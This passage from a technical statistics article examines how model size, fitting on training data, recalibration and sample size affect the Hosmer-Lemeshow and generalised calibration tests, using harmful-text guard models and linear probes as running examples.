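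Ebrahim (2026), in *Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer–Lemeshow test*, found an error in the opposite direction that fits this account. In simulations with 400 cases, 100 inputs and no replicates, Ebrahim replaced the $G-2$ rule with a stricter reference distribution that allows for the fitted parameters. Its mean was about 6.0, which the heuristic also gives for 101 parameters, and the test rejected correct models 17.8% of the time. If the denominator shrinks as well, the statistic should still average about 8, and comparing it with a distribution whose mean is 6 would falsely reject about 17% of correct models.

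That calculation can't be the whole explanation, because a variant of the test that checks only for smooth patterns in the gaps rejected 28.4% of correct models, more than the shrinking denominator would produce. Ebrahim attributes the excess rejections to a known bias in maximum likelihood when the number of inputs is a sizeable fraction of the number of cases.

### Evidence from real data

There is less evidence from outside simulations. Blanchard's doctoral dissertation, *Assessing whether the number of predictors affect the power of the Hosmer-Lemeshow* (2016), examined large data sets. In simulations with one to five predictors, power barely changed. Power with five predictors was slightly lower than with one but slightly higher than with two. In data from ALLHAT, a large clinical trial of treatments for high blood pressure, power fell as Blanchard added predictors.

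The heuristic predicts the flat simulation result, because six parameters are negligible compared with the thousands of distinct inputs that continuous predictors produce in a large sample. But five yes-or-no predictors can produce only 32 distinct inputs, however many patients are in the trial, so $d/m$ would be 6/32, or 0.19. This might help explain the ALLHAT result, although adding predictors can also reduce the misfit that the test is meant to detect.

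*A Study on Reproducibility and the Reliability of the Hosmer-Lemeshow Test* (Yang and Yang, 2025) refitted nine published logistic regressions using the original researchers' data. For eight of them, the test's p-value was above 0.05 with every number of groups from 5 to 16. Yang and Yang then built larger models from the same data and showed that the published ones had missed useful information. This is good evidence that researchers rely too heavily on the test, but it is little evidence about the effect of model size, since the published models had only one to six predictors. A model can also be calibrated even if it leaves out a useful predictor, and the test should not reject such a model.

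One of the nine models may be a real example of the extreme case, $d = m$. It had 421 cases, a single predictor and a p-value of 1.0. If the predictor is categorical, with a separate parameter for each level, the predicted rate in each category must equal the observed rate. The model would then have passed the test regardless of the outcomes.

### Overconfidence grows with the model

So far, "correct" has meant that the model has the right form. A model with the right form can still be miscalibrated, because its coefficients are only estimates. Ebrahim treats correct form and calibration as separate hypotheses. They become equivalent as the number of cases grows while the number of parameters stays fixed, but they differ when the number of parameters is a sizeable fraction of the number of cases.

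Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, worked out the direction of the error. They assumed that the inputs are normally distributed, that the true model is a logistic regression and that the analyst fits it without any penalty on large coefficients. They let $d$ and $n$ grow together with a fixed ratio between them. For every predicted probability $p$ above 0.5, the true rate is then lower than $p$, and when $d/n$ is small,

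$$p - P(Y=1 \mid \hat p = p) \;\approx\; C_p\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0.$$

By the same logic, the true rate is higher than the prediction when the prediction is below 0.5. The model is therefore overconfident throughout, even though it has the right form and far more cases than parameters. Under the standard theory, which assumes a fixed number of parameters and a growing sample, overconfidence and underconfidence would be about equally likely.

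The error arises because the fitted coefficients are too large overall, which makes the predictions too extreme, and because they give the wrong relative weight to different inputs, which adds noise. Bai and colleagues confirmed the result in simulations with 100 parameters and between 400 and 10,000 cases. For coefficients of the size they used and a predicted probability of 0.8, a first-order calculation gives an overstatement of about 1.5 percentage points with 100 cases per parameter, and between seven and eight points with 20.

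Logistic regression was also overconfident on images, which aren't normally distributed. The model was trained on 25,000 pictures from five categories, with 3,072 features per picture, and was overconfident on test pictures. The model having the wrong form could have explained this, so a second regression was trained on new labels generated from the first, which made the model's form correct. The second regression was even more overconfident.

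The HL test can't detect this overconfidence on the fitting data, because maximum likelihood removes the evidence of it. Multiplying the log-odds by a number below 1, as temperature scaling does, could reduce the overconfidence. The best multiplier, called the calibration slope, is exactly 1 on the fitting data, because the residuals weighted by the log-odds already add up to zero. On new data it is below 1, and it falls further as $d/n$ rises. With replicates, the test becomes less likely to reject even as the true miscalibration grows. Without replicates, it still rejects about 5% of models, even if the predictions are off by several points.

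Penalties on large coefficients can reverse the problem. They pull predictions towards the average, which Bai and colleagues expect to reduce miscalibration in general. But the equations that balance the residuals no longer hold, so the predictions appear too close to the average on the fitting data. In Ebrahim's simulations with 400 cases and 100 inputs, the HL test was most likely to reject the model when its probabilities were most accurate. The best penalty reduced the average error of the predicted probabilities from 0.186 to 0.133, but the test's rejection rate rose from 17.8% to 99.0%.

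Ebrahim found the same pattern in a real model that diagnoses glaucoma from 62 measurements of the eye. Unpenalised maximum likelihood had no solution for these 196 eyes, so the model needed a penalty. The calibration slope on the fitting data was 2.43, and the HL p-value was below 0.00001. Correcting for the penalty raised the p-value to about 0.03, which is much weaker evidence of misfit.

### A network scored on its own training data

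The same kind of equation applies to neural networks. Suppose developers train a guard model by maximum likelihood on texts labelled harmful or harmless. If $z_i$ is the log-odds that the network computes for text $i$, then at any minimum of the training loss without penalties,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \theta_k}\,(y_i - \hat p_i) = 0$$

for every parameter $\theta_k$. In a logistic regression, the derivative is just the input $x_{ik}$. A guard with billions of parameters has many more equations than training texts. If it is flexible enough to adjust the log-odds of each text independently, the equations can hold only if every residual is zero.

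The network can't reach that point exactly, because its probabilities never equal 0 or 1, but continued training moves it closer. Logistic regression behaves the same way when it has more inputs than cases. Bai and colleagues note that its coefficients then grow without limit during training, and the model approaches a step function that gives almost every case a probability near 0 or 1.

Suppose a guard scores 500 harmful training texts at around 0.999 and 500 harmless ones at around 0.001. In each group of 100, the observed and expected numbers of harmful texts differ by only 0.1, which adds about 0.1 to the HL statistic. The total is 1.0, and the p-value on 8 degrees of freedom is 0.998. If only 95% of new texts with scores around 0.999 were harmful, a single group of 100 would add about 240 to the statistic. The result on the training data doesn't reveal this miscalibration, and more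 labels for the same texts wouldn't help unless they disagreed with the old ones.

Developers often stop training earlier or add penalties, so a real guard may not look this good on its training data. It might fail the test for the same reason as the glaucoma model. The p-value depends on how long the developers trained the network and how strong the penalties were, so it isn't evidence about calibration on new text. Near-replicates could worsen this problem, for example if the training set contains many paraphrases of the same harmful request. These problems don't arise with held-out data, because its labels had no influence on the scores.

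Recalibration can partly restore the original test's usefulness. One method, Platt scaling, multiplies a model's log-odds by one number and adds another, and the analyst chooses both by maximum likelihood on data not used to fit the model. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, call unpenalised logistic regression "grossly mis-calibrated" when the numbers of inputs and cases grow together. They prove that Platt scaling corrects the calibration of such models as the recalibration sample grows, if the inputs are normally distributed and the true probabilities follow a curve very close to the logistic one.

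Platt scaling fits only two parameters, however large the network is. The recalibrated scores are the predictions of a logistic regression whose only input is the network's log-odds. The $G-2$ rule is therefore reasonable again if an analyst runs the HL test on the recalibration data, unless those data contain only a few distinct scores. In that sample, the test can detect a bend in the relationship between scores and outcomes, but not an error in the overall level or slope, because the fit has already removed both.

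## Whether the generalised test restores the lost power

The generalised Hosmer-Lemeshow (GHL) test groups the data like the original, but it accounts for how fitting the model shrinks the differences between observed and expected events. Surjanovic and colleagues designed it for a wide family of regressions. Surjanovic and Loughin then tried it on logistic regressions with replicates, where the original test loses power.

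### How the statistic works

Let $r$ be the list of gaps, $O_g - E_g$, for the $G$ groups. In matrix notation, the original statistic is

$$\hat C = r^\top D^{-1} r,$$

where $D$ has the group variances $n_g\bar p_g(1-\bar p_g)$ on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The zeros mean that the formula treats the gaps as independent. The number of parameters doesn't appear in $D$ at all.

The GHL test replaces $D$ with an estimate of the covariance matrix that the gaps have after fitting:

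$$\Sigma = A\left(V - VX(X^\top V X)^{-1}X^\top V\right)A^\top.$$

The diagonal matrix $V$ contains $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ for each case. $X$ contains the inputs, with one row per case and a column of ones for the intercept, and $A$ adds up the cases in each group. The first part, $AVA^\top$, is the variance the counts would have if the predictions were fixed in advance. The second part is the variance that fitting removes. It comes from the hat matrix, $H = V^{1/2}X(X^\top VX)^{-1}X^\top V^{1/2}$, which describes how strongly the fitted values follow the outcomes.

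To see what the correction does, take the earlier group of 50 English and 50 Bengali texts, of which 5 and 15 are harmful, and suppose that a logistic regression with only an intercept gave them all a score of 0.2. If the two languages are the groups, the gaps are −5 and +5. Without fitting, each gap would have a variance of 50 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8. But the intercept forces the gaps to add up to zero, so

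$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ -4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each variance has halved, and the gaps are perfectly negatively correlated. This matrix has no ordinary inverse, because the sum of the gaps has zero variance. The GHL test therefore uses the pseudoinverse, $\Sigma^+$, which inverts the matrix in the directions where the gaps can vary and ignores the others:

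$$X^2_{\text{GHL}} = r^\top \Sigma^+ r.$$

The test statistic is 6.25. The degrees of freedom equal the rank of $\Sigma$, the number of directions left, which is one here. The 5% threshold is therefore 3.84, and the test rejects the model.

With ten groups, Surjanovic and Loughin found that the rank is usually $G-1 = 9$, one more than the original test's 8 degrees of freedom. The difference comes from the two constraints behind the $G-2$ rule. *A modified Hosmer-Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test for asymmetric links* (2026) shows that, for a close relative of the original statistic, only the first constraint reduces the variance in one direction to exactly zero. The second leaves a little variance in the direction corresponding to the slope of the calibration curve. The GHL test divides that direction by its own small variance, so it counts as much as any other.

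### Tsiatis's test

Anastasios Tsiatis had already published a test in 1980 that accounts for correlations between the gaps. For logistic regression, it is identical to the GHL test if both use the same groups. Tsiatis, however, grouped cases by their inputs, using regions chosen before seeing the data, instead of by predicted probability. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, runs Tsiatis's test by checking whether adding an indicator for each region to the regression would improve the fit.

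The language example is a Tsiatis test. Grouping texts by an input can reveal an error that grouping by score hides, but only if the analyst picks a relevant input. Grouping the same texts by length might not reveal it.

Surjanovic and colleagues proved that the chi-squared distribution also holds in large samples when the groups depend on the fitted probabilities, and they extended the test to other regressions. They choose the group boundaries so that the sum of $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ is about equal in each group, which differs slightly from the usual method of equalising the number of cases.

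### What the correction repairs

In Surjanovic and Loughin's simulations with replicates, the GHL statistic didn't shrink as parameters were added to the model, unlike the original Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic. With up to 25 parameters, its mean stayed near 9 and its variance near 18, the values expected for a chi-squared variable with 9 degrees of freedom.

The simulations used only correct models, so they don't measure how many more wrong models the generalised test rejects. The heuristic from the previous section gives a rough estimate. With 500 cases, 50 distinct inputs and 25 parameters, the original statistic is only about 0.53 times as large as it should be. If a model is wrong enough for the GHL test to reject it 80% of the time, the original test would reject it only about 23% of the time.

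The correction can't recover evidence that fitting has removed, because a gap of zero divided by a smaller variance is still zero. Like the original test, the GHL test can't detect the overconfidence that comes from estimating many coefficients, because its null hypothesis is only that the model has the right form.

### What the correction costs

Surjanovic and Loughin warn that the GHL test can reject correct models too often, especially complex ones. They suggest that estimating the off-diagonal elements of $\Sigma$ adds noise to the statistic in small samples.

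Another likely cause is the shrinking denominator described in the previous section. The GHL test corrects for the shrunken gaps but still uses variances that are too small, so its statistic should be too large by a factor of about $1/(1-d/n)$. With ten groups, the type I error rate would be 5.3% with 100 cases per parameter, 6.5% with 20, 8.5% with ten, 18% with four and 49% with two. This is only a heuristic, but the figure for four cases per parameter is close to the 17.8% in Ebrahim's simulations of a similar correction.

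Surjanovic and Loughin recommend the GHL test for clustered data if

$$d \le \min\left(\frac{n}{20}, \frac{m}{2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of cases and $m$ the number of distinct inputs, or of clusters if the copies are only approximate. With 500 cases and 50 distinct inputs, both limits are 25, which was also the largest model they tried. They urge caution beyond that size. If there is no clustering, they consider the original test adequate. If the sample is small, the data are clustered and the model is too large for the rule, they suggest running both tests, because the GHL test may overstate the misfit and the original may understate it. Agreement between the two is then some reassurance.

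Ebrahim's test, EDGE, uses the same kind of covariance matrix but checks only whether the gaps follow a few smooth patterns, by default a tilt, a bend and a double bend. It has at most three degrees of freedom on fitting data, however many groups there are. Over 158 simulated scenarios, its power was on average 6.4 percentage points higher than that of the original test with ten groups. Its power was 46 points lower than the original test's when the errors swung back and forth too quickly for a smooth pattern to follow. Most of the simulated models had only one to three inputs, so these results don't show how EDGE performs on large models.

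### A linear probe

A linear probe is a logistic regression whose inputs are a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Developers can train a probe to detect harmful requests. A probe has far fewer parameters than a guard model but far more than a typical medical regression.

Suppose a probe uses 4,096 activations from each text. Ignoring the intercept, the rule requires at least 81,920 labelled examples, of which at least 8,192 must be distinct. The probe would have over 160 times as many parameters as the largest model in the simulations, so we don't know whether the rule works at that size. With only 10,000 examples, or about 2.4 per parameter, the heuristic suggests that the test would reject correct probes more than a third of the time.

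A probe that only just meets the rule could still be badly calibrated. With 20 cases per parameter, it would be overconfident by seven to eight percentage points at a predicted probability of 0.8, according to the calculation in the previous section. If the probe's form were correct, the GHL test would reject it only slightly more than 5% of the time. The formula for $\Sigma$ also assumes no penalty on large coefficients, but developers often use one when fitting probes.

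Compressing the activations into 50 combinations, chosen without looking at the labels, would lower the rule's requirement to 1,000 examples, including 100 distinct ones. However, 50 parameters is still twice as many as the simulations covered.

A simpler option is to freeze the probe and test it on new texts. The second part of $\Sigma$ then disappears, and the test has $G$ degrees of freedom, as the original test does on held-out data.

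The only remaining difference between the two tests is how they calculate each group's variance. The GHL test sums $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the individual texts, while the original uses the group's mean score. This matters when a group covers a wide range of scores, as the top group often does in ordinary guard traffic. Suppose a group has 50 texts with a score of 0.1 and 50 with a score of 0.9. The original formula gives a variance of 25, but the correct value is 9. A gap of seven between the observed and expected counts then adds 5.4 to the GHL statistic, compared with 2.0 to the original.

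### When the matrix becomes zero

When the analyst tests a model on the data used to fit it, the correction leaves less to test as the number of parameters $d$ approaches the number of distinct inputs $m$, and nothing when the two are equal. If tied scores stay in the same group, the rank of $\Sigma$ can't exceed $m-d$. With 50 distinct inputs and 45 parameters, at most five directions remain to test, however many groups the analyst uses.

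If the inputs are not redundant, $\Sigma$ is zero once $d$ reaches $m$. In the earlier example of three prompt types and three parameters, every gap is zero and has zero variance. The pseudoinverse of a zero matrix is also zero, so a program might report a statistic of 0, but the test has no degrees of freedom and therefore no p-value.

The same applies to a guard model flexible enough to fit every training text separately, so the GHL test can't restore the lost power when the whole network is checked on its own training data.

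### Predicting the residuals

Statisticians have developed other tests for regressions with more inputs than cases. When a regression has at least as many inputs as cases, and no redundancy, some set of coefficients will reproduce the true probability of every case in the data, so without further restrictions no data could show that the model has the wrong form. The tests therefore usually assume sparsity, which means that only a few coefficients are nonzero. The null hypothesis is that a sparse regression is correct.

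Shah and Bühlmann (2017), in *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models*, proposed testing a model's fit by trying to predict its residuals. If the model has captured everything the inputs reveal about the outcome, its residuals are just noise, so if another method can predict them, the model has missed something. In data on 442 diabetes patients, a standard test for missing squared terms and interactions gave a p-value of about 10%, but the residual-prediction test gave one below 1%.

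Their method is for continuous outcomes. Janková, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models*, extended the idea to logistic regression. Their test has four steps:

1. Split the data into a main half and an auxiliary half. Fit a lasso logistic regression to each, which penalises coefficients so that many become exactly zero.
2. In the auxiliary half, train a flexible method, such as a random forest, to predict the residuals from the inputs.
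3. Use it to predict the residuals in the main half, and remove the part of these predictions that a weighted sum of the inputs could explain. Rescale what is left into weights $w_i$ whose squares add up to 1.
4. Calculate the weighted sum of the main half's standardised residuals:

$$T = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{y_i - \hat p_i}{\sqrt{\tilde p_i(1-\tilde p_i)}}$$

Here $\hat p_i$ comes from the regression fitted to the main half and $\tilde p_i$ from the auxiliary one. If the predicted residuals resemble the real ones, $T$ is large. The test rejects the model at the 5% level when $T$ exceeds 1.645.

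The third step reduces the bias that the lasso penalty causes in the residuals even if the model is correct. This bias follows weighted sums of the inputs, so weights that are nearly unrelated to the inputs cancel most of it. Splitting the data prevents the random forest from learning the noise in the residuals it will later be tested on.

Janková and colleagues prove that $T$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples if the sparse regression is correct, whichever method predicts the residuals. The proof requires that the true probabilities are not too close to 0 or 1, and that the number of inputs that matter is small compared with $\sqrt{n}/\ln p$, where $p$ is the total number of inputs. For a probe with 4,096 activations and 10,000 texts in the main half, that ratio is about 12. The result would therefore apply to a probe that uses a handful of activations,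 but probably not to one that uses hundreds.

In their main simulations, they used 800 cases and 500 inputs, of which five mattered. The true model also contained either the square of an input or an interaction between two inputs, which the regression left out. As a benchmark, they ran the same test with only the five relevant inputs. These are the rejection rates when the correlation between neighbouring inputs was 0.6:

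| Omitted term | Strength | Residual-prediction test | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0 | 4% | 2% |
| Square | 0.5 | 18% | 35% |
| Square | 1 | 82% | 92% |
| Square | 1.5 | 94% | 100% |
| Interaction | 1 | 14% | 70% |
| Interaction | 2 | 96% | 100% |
| Interaction | 3 | 100% | 100% |

The test detects large errors reliably, but weak interactions are much harder to find among 495 irrelevant inputs. In a more realistic setting based on the activity of 500 genes in smokers with suspected lung cancer, it rejected 5% of correct models, 77% of models that left out squared terms and 81% of those that left out interactions. In a smaller comparison with 300 cases and ten inputs, it had more power than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test in most scenarios.

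The evidence on false rejections is weaker. The rates for the 500-input simulations come from only 50 data sets, so a true rate of 5% could easily appear as 2% or 8%. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Model checking for high dimensional generalized linear models based on random projections*, ran 1,000 data sets per setting, including some with the same numbers of cases and inputs. They found that the residual-prediction test did not always keep its false rejection rate at 5%.

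### Newer tests for large models

Chen and colleagues compared the residual-prediction test with their own, which combines all the inputs into one number, using random weights, and checks whether cases with similar values have similar residuals. In logistic regressions, their test had more power in every scenario except one, where the model had only ten inputs and the missing term was an interaction between uncorrelated inputs. With more inputs, neither test detected that interaction well. They also applied their test to 208 sonar recordings of metal cylinders and rocks, each with 60 measurements. Four versions of the test gave p-values between 0.002 and 0.046, which suggests that a sparse logistic regression is too simple for these data.

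In *Asymptotic Distribution-Free Tests for Ultra-high Dimensional Parametric Regressions via Projected Empirical Processes*, Tan, Tang and Zhu (2026) argue that the residual-prediction test can miss errors because it checks only one pattern in the residuals. They use half the data to find promising combinations of inputs and the other half to test them, then swap the halves and merge the p-values. Their final version adds a test for rapidly changing errors, which their main test is less likely to catch.

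These methods still require a sparse regression, so they don't apply to a neural network. In *SPARK*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2026) offer a test that does. They train a model on part of the data and calculate its residuals on the rest. Their statistic compares every pair of held-out cases and increases when similar inputs have residuals with the same sign. They recalculate it many times after randomly flipping the residuals' signs to see how large it would be by chance.

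Liu and colleagues tried the generalised test on neural networks, using 1,000 images of handwritten fours and nines. One network had about 110,000 parameters, far more than the number of images. When they trained it on 25%, 50% and 75% of the images, the median p-values were 0.000, 0.013 and 0.118. They conclude that the network's predictions approach the true probabilities slowly as the training data increases. But training on 25% of the images leaves 750 for each test, while training on 75% leaves only 250, so lower power may explain part of the increase in the p-value.

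A classifier that any of these residual-based tests rejects isn't necessarily miscalibrated. The earlier classifier that scored every text 0.10 was perfectly calibrated, but the words in each text would help predict the residuals, so with enough data SPARK would reject it. Grouping held-out texts by score tests calibration directly.

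## How much held-out data the test needs

A guard model is frozen when its weights, prompt template and recalibration no longer change. If an analyst runs the Hosmer-Lemeshow test on new texts scored by a frozen model, the model's number of parameters affects neither the type I error rate nor the power. The power depends on the number of texts, the size of the gaps between predicted and true probabilities, and where on the probability scale those gaps occur.

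### Why the number of parameters drops out

Suppose the guard gives text $i$ a score of $s_i$ before anyone labels it. If the guard is calibrated, the label $y_i$ is 1 with probability $s_i$, so the residual has

$$E[y_i - s_i] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y_i - s_i) = s_i(1-s_i).$$

If the labels are independent, the gap in a group has a mean of zero and a variance equal to the sum of these terms. This is enough to give the test $G$ degrees of freedom on held-out data.

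The argument does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies equally to a regression with three parameters, a network with 27 billion and a person's guesses. Its first step fails on the data used to fit the model, because $s_i$ then depends on $y_i$.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory describe tests of this kind as largely untested on neural networks. It is therefore unclear how well the tests detect the errors that networks typically make on held-out data. The lack of testing casts little doubt on the type I error rate, which follows from the argument above.

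The test labels must not have influenced the scores. An analyst who tries twenty prompt templates and keeps the one with the lowest ECE on the test set has let the labels influence the scores, even though no weights changed. The labels must also be independent of one another, which is often untrue when one user or event produces several outcomes.

The analyst can choose texts by their scores. Calibration concerns how often texts at each score are harmful, so sampling some scores more heavily than others doesn't change whether the guard is calibrated. Henzi and colleagues rely on the same property when they suggest splitting data systematically by predicted probability. If 90% of traffic has scores below 0.05, an analyst could label 200 texts from each tenth of the scale instead of 2,000 random ones. Choosing texts by their labels, for example to balance harmful and harmless ones, would change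 the base rate and could make a calibrated guard fail the test.

### If recalibration uses the test data

Developers sometimes fit a recalibration map and test it on the same labels. The network's parameters still don't matter, but the map's parameters do.

| Map fitted to the test data | Fitted parameters | Degrees of freedom with ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | about 9 |
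| Platt scaling | 2 | about 8 |
| Isotonic regression | one per step | no usable test |

Temperature scaling imposes one of the two constraints behind the $G-2$ rule, the one on the log-odds, and Platt scaling imposes both. An analyst who still uses 10 degrees of freedom will reject calibrated scores only about 3% of the time after temperature scaling and 2% after Platt scaling, and the test will also lose power. SAS's *The HPLOGISTIC Procedure* describes a DFREDUCE option that sets how many degrees of freedom to subtract.

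These figures are approximate because they assume that texts in the same group have similar log-odds. If predicted probabilities in the top group range from 0.05 to 1, it is safer after Platt scaling to apply the generalised test of Surjanovic and colleagues to the two-parameter regression.

Isotonic regression sets each step to the observed rate of harm among the texts on that step. If tied scores stay in the same group, every gap is then zero, as in the earlier example of three prompt types, no matter how bad the guard's original scores were.

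Fitting the map on half the data and testing it on the other half restores the full $G$ degrees of freedom but leaves only half the labels for the test.

### From a gap to a sample size

If the guard is miscalibrated, the gaps no longer have a mean of zero. The statistic then roughly follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which describes a sum of squared normal variables whose means are not all zero. Its second parameter, the noncentrality $\lambda$, is the sum of the squared means:

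$$\lambda = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{n_g\,\delta_g^2}{\bar p_g(1-\bar p_g)},$$

where $\delta_g$ is the difference between the true rate of harm in group $g$ and the mean score. On average, the statistic equals $G + \lambda$. With ten groups, the test has 80% power when $\lambda$ is about 16.2 and 90% power when it is about 20.5.

Because $\lambda$ is proportional to the number of texts, we can use a pilot study to estimate how many the test needs. In the worked example with 1,000 texts, the statistic was 34.5. Subtracting the ten degrees of freedom gives an estimate of 24.5 for $\lambda$, or 0.0245 per text. About 660 texts would give 80% power to detect errors of that size.

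An analyst without a pilot study can start from the smallest ECE worth detecting. The product $\bar p_g(1-\bar p_g)$ is never more than 1/4, and the average of the squared gaps is never less than the square of the average absolute gap. Therefore

$$\lambda \;\ge\; 4\sum_{g=1}^{G} n_g\,\delta_g^2 \;\ge\; 4n\,\text{ECE}^2.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 16.2 shows that about $4/\text{ECE}^2$ texts are enough for 80% power, whatever the shape of the error. Fewer will do if the scores are far from 0.5, where the variance is smaller:

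| True ECE | Texts needed at most | Texts needed if scores are near 0.1 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,600 | 580 |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 3,700 |
| 0.01 | 41,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.005 | 160,000 | 58,000 |

These numbers come from the derivation, not an experiment, and apply only to gaps measured on the test's own groups. Published ECE figures for guard models often use equal-width bands or the model's confidence in its verdict. A guard model could have an ECE of 0.05 across fifteen equal-width bands and much smaller gaps across ten equal-sized groups, because overestimates and underestimates in the same group cancel out.

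The formula also needs the true ECE, and estimates from small samples are too high. The ECE in the worked example was 0.042, but a perfectly calibrated guard with the same scores would have had an average ECE of about 0.027 on 1,000 texts.

Silva Filho and colleagues cite experiments in which a multiclass version of the test had satisfactory power with more than 400 cases. For two classes and ten groups, the formula guarantees 80% power with 400 cases only if the ECE is 0.10 or more. An operator who wants to detect smaller errors needs far more than 400 labelled cases.

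### When harm is rare

Suppose every text has a score close to $p$, but the true probability of harm is $2p$. The gap is then $p$, so

$$\lambda = \frac{np^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{np}{1-p}, \qquad n \approx \frac{16(1-p)}{p}.$$

An analyst needs about 1,600 texts to detect a doubled risk at $p = 0.01$ and 16,000 at $p = 0.001$. The formula slightly overestimates these numbers, because doubling the risk also nearly doubles the variance of the counts, which makes large test statistics more common. With either sample size, the guard's scores imply about 16 harmful texts, or 1.6 in each of ten groups, which is well below the usual minimum of five per group.

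With even fewer expected events, the test can reject a calibrated guard twice as often as intended. Suppose 1,000 texts have scores close to 0.001 and are split into ten groups of 100, so each group has 0.1 expected harmful texts. The statistic exceeds the 18.31 cutoff if two harmful texts fall in the same group, or if there are three or more in total. With a calibrated guard, this would happen about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

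A toy example from Silva Filho and colleagues shows how much one small count can affect the HL statistic. It has 30 cases, three classes and five groups. One cell, with 0.4 expected cases and 3 observed, contributes 16.9 of the statistic's total of 25.3. They give a p-value of 0.0003, using 6 degrees of freedom. If the scores were fixed in advance, the test should use 10 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.005, but neither p-value is reliable with counts this small.

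Merging neighbouring groups, as in the worked example, can leave very few groups. *Assessing Calibration of Logistic Regression Models* (Lemeshow, 2018) gives an example with 200 intensive-care patients in which six of the ten groups have fewer than three expected deaths. Merging them until every expected count is at least five would leave only three groups.

Lemeshow warns that merging groups reduces power, and that a test with fewer than six groups will almost always indicate that the model fits. But he also reports simulations in which power fell as the number of groups increased. Both can happen because merging groups lowers the $\lambda$ needed for 80% power, from 16.2 with ten groups to 10.9 with three, but can also lower $\lambda$ itself. Power rises if the guard errs in the same direction throughout each merged group, because $\lambda$ then barely changes. If it errs in opposite directions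 within a group, the gaps cancel and power falls.

The warning against using fewer than six groups makes most sense for models tested on the data they were fitted to, because fitting removes about two degrees of freedom. On held-out data, the test can detect even with a single group that a safety classifier's scores are too low overall.

**Simulated p-values.** An analyst can also avoid the chi-squared approximation altogether. Silva Filho and colleagues describe a method that works for any measure of calibration:

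1. Keep the scores fixed and draw a new label for each text, making it harmful with a probability equal to its score.
2. Calculate the statistic using the new labels.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
4. Take the share of simulated statistics that are at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

The simulated labels come from a guard that is calibrated by construction, so the method stays accurate when expected counts are tiny. On the toy example, Silva Filho and colleagues used the method with a version of ECE and got a p-value of about 0.016. The method corrects the type I error rate, but it can't give the test enough power when there are too few harmful texts.

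If the main worry is that the guard underestimates risk everywhere, the analyst can compare the total number of harmful texts with the sum of the scores. This tests one parameter instead of ten, so it needs less data. With 9,000 texts scored near 0.001, the expected total is 9. A test that rejects calibration at 15 or more harmful texts would reject a calibrated guard 4% of the time and a guard whose scores are half the true risk 79% of the time. These probabilities come directly from the distribution of the count, so small expected numbers are not a problem. But like the HL test with a single group, this test can miss errors that cancel out.

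Choosing texts by score can provide plenty with scores near 0.5, but it doesn't help much with very low scores. To check whether texts scored 0.001 are harmful only once in 1,000 times, an operator still has to label thousands of them.

### Scores close to 0 and 1

Guard models often give scores very close to 0 or 1. Suppose a group contains 100 texts with a score of 0.9999. The expected number of harmless texts is 0.01, and the variance is also about 0.01. A single harmless text adds 98 to the statistic, which gives a p-value far below one in a trillion. But a calibrated guard would have at least one harmless text in this group 1% of the time. Simulating the p-value would correct this error.

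Labelling errors matter much more at scores near 1. If labellers wrongly mark 1% of harmful texts as harmless, any score above 0.99 will be too high to match the share of texts labelled harmful. A test with enough texts will then reject a guard that gives scores of 0.9999, even if all of those texts are harmful. Before blaming the guard, the analyst should have someone relabel the few texts that contribute most to the statistic.

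When a predicted probability is exactly 0 or 1, its variance is zero and the formula breaks down. Henzi and colleagues point out that one label contradicting such a prediction is enough to reject calibration with certainty, since an event with a probability of 0 should never happen. This is correct if the model's probability really is 0, but the score may have been rounded. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, any probability above about 0.998 becomes exactly 1. Calculating the score from the two logits in a more precise format avoids this rounding.

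SAS prevents division by zero by keeping each group's mean score at least 2.5 × 10⁻¹² away from 0 and 1. When a group is at that limit, SAS can compute the statistic, but the result isn't meaningful. In a group of 100 texts, one label that contradicts the scores adds about four billion to the statistic.

Rounding also creates ties. If 35% of texts have a score of exactly 1, an analyst can't divide the texts into equal tenths without separating some that have the same score. Under two of the grouping rules that Henzi and colleagues tried, the software ignores repeated boundaries, so it may produce fewer groups than the analyst requested. The degrees of freedom should equal the number of groups that remain. More precise scores would break many of these ties. Texts whose unrounded scores are equal should form their own group.

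### Trivial gaps in very large samples

With a million labelled texts, the test has at least 80% power to detect an ECE of 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, even though few operators would change anything because of an error that small.

In *Examining Model Fit for Logistic Regression on Large Data Sets*, Connelly and Lalonde describe running into the problem at work. One of them fitted a regression to over a million observations and tried several other reasonable models, but the HL test rejected them all. Statisticians have proposed at least four remedies.

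#### More groups

Lemeshow presents a formula, developed with two colleagues, for samples of 1,000 to 25,000:

$$G = \max\left(10,\; \min\left(\frac{m}{2},\; \frac{n-m}{2},\; 2 + 8\left(\frac{n}{1000}\right)^2\right)\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of events. If events are common enough, the formula gives 34 groups for 2,000 cases and 130 for 4,000. It is meant to keep power close to that of the test with 1,000 cases and ten groups. With many groups, the $\lambda$ needed for a given power grows roughly as $\sqrt{G}$, while the actual $\lambda$ grows as $n$. The number of groups must therefore grow as $n^2$ to hold power constant.

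At 25,000 cases, this method uses about 5,000 groups of five, and with more cases the groups would be too small. Yu, Xu and Zhu (2017) object in *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow test for large data sets* that the method fails above 25,000 cases and performs poorly for some models even below that.

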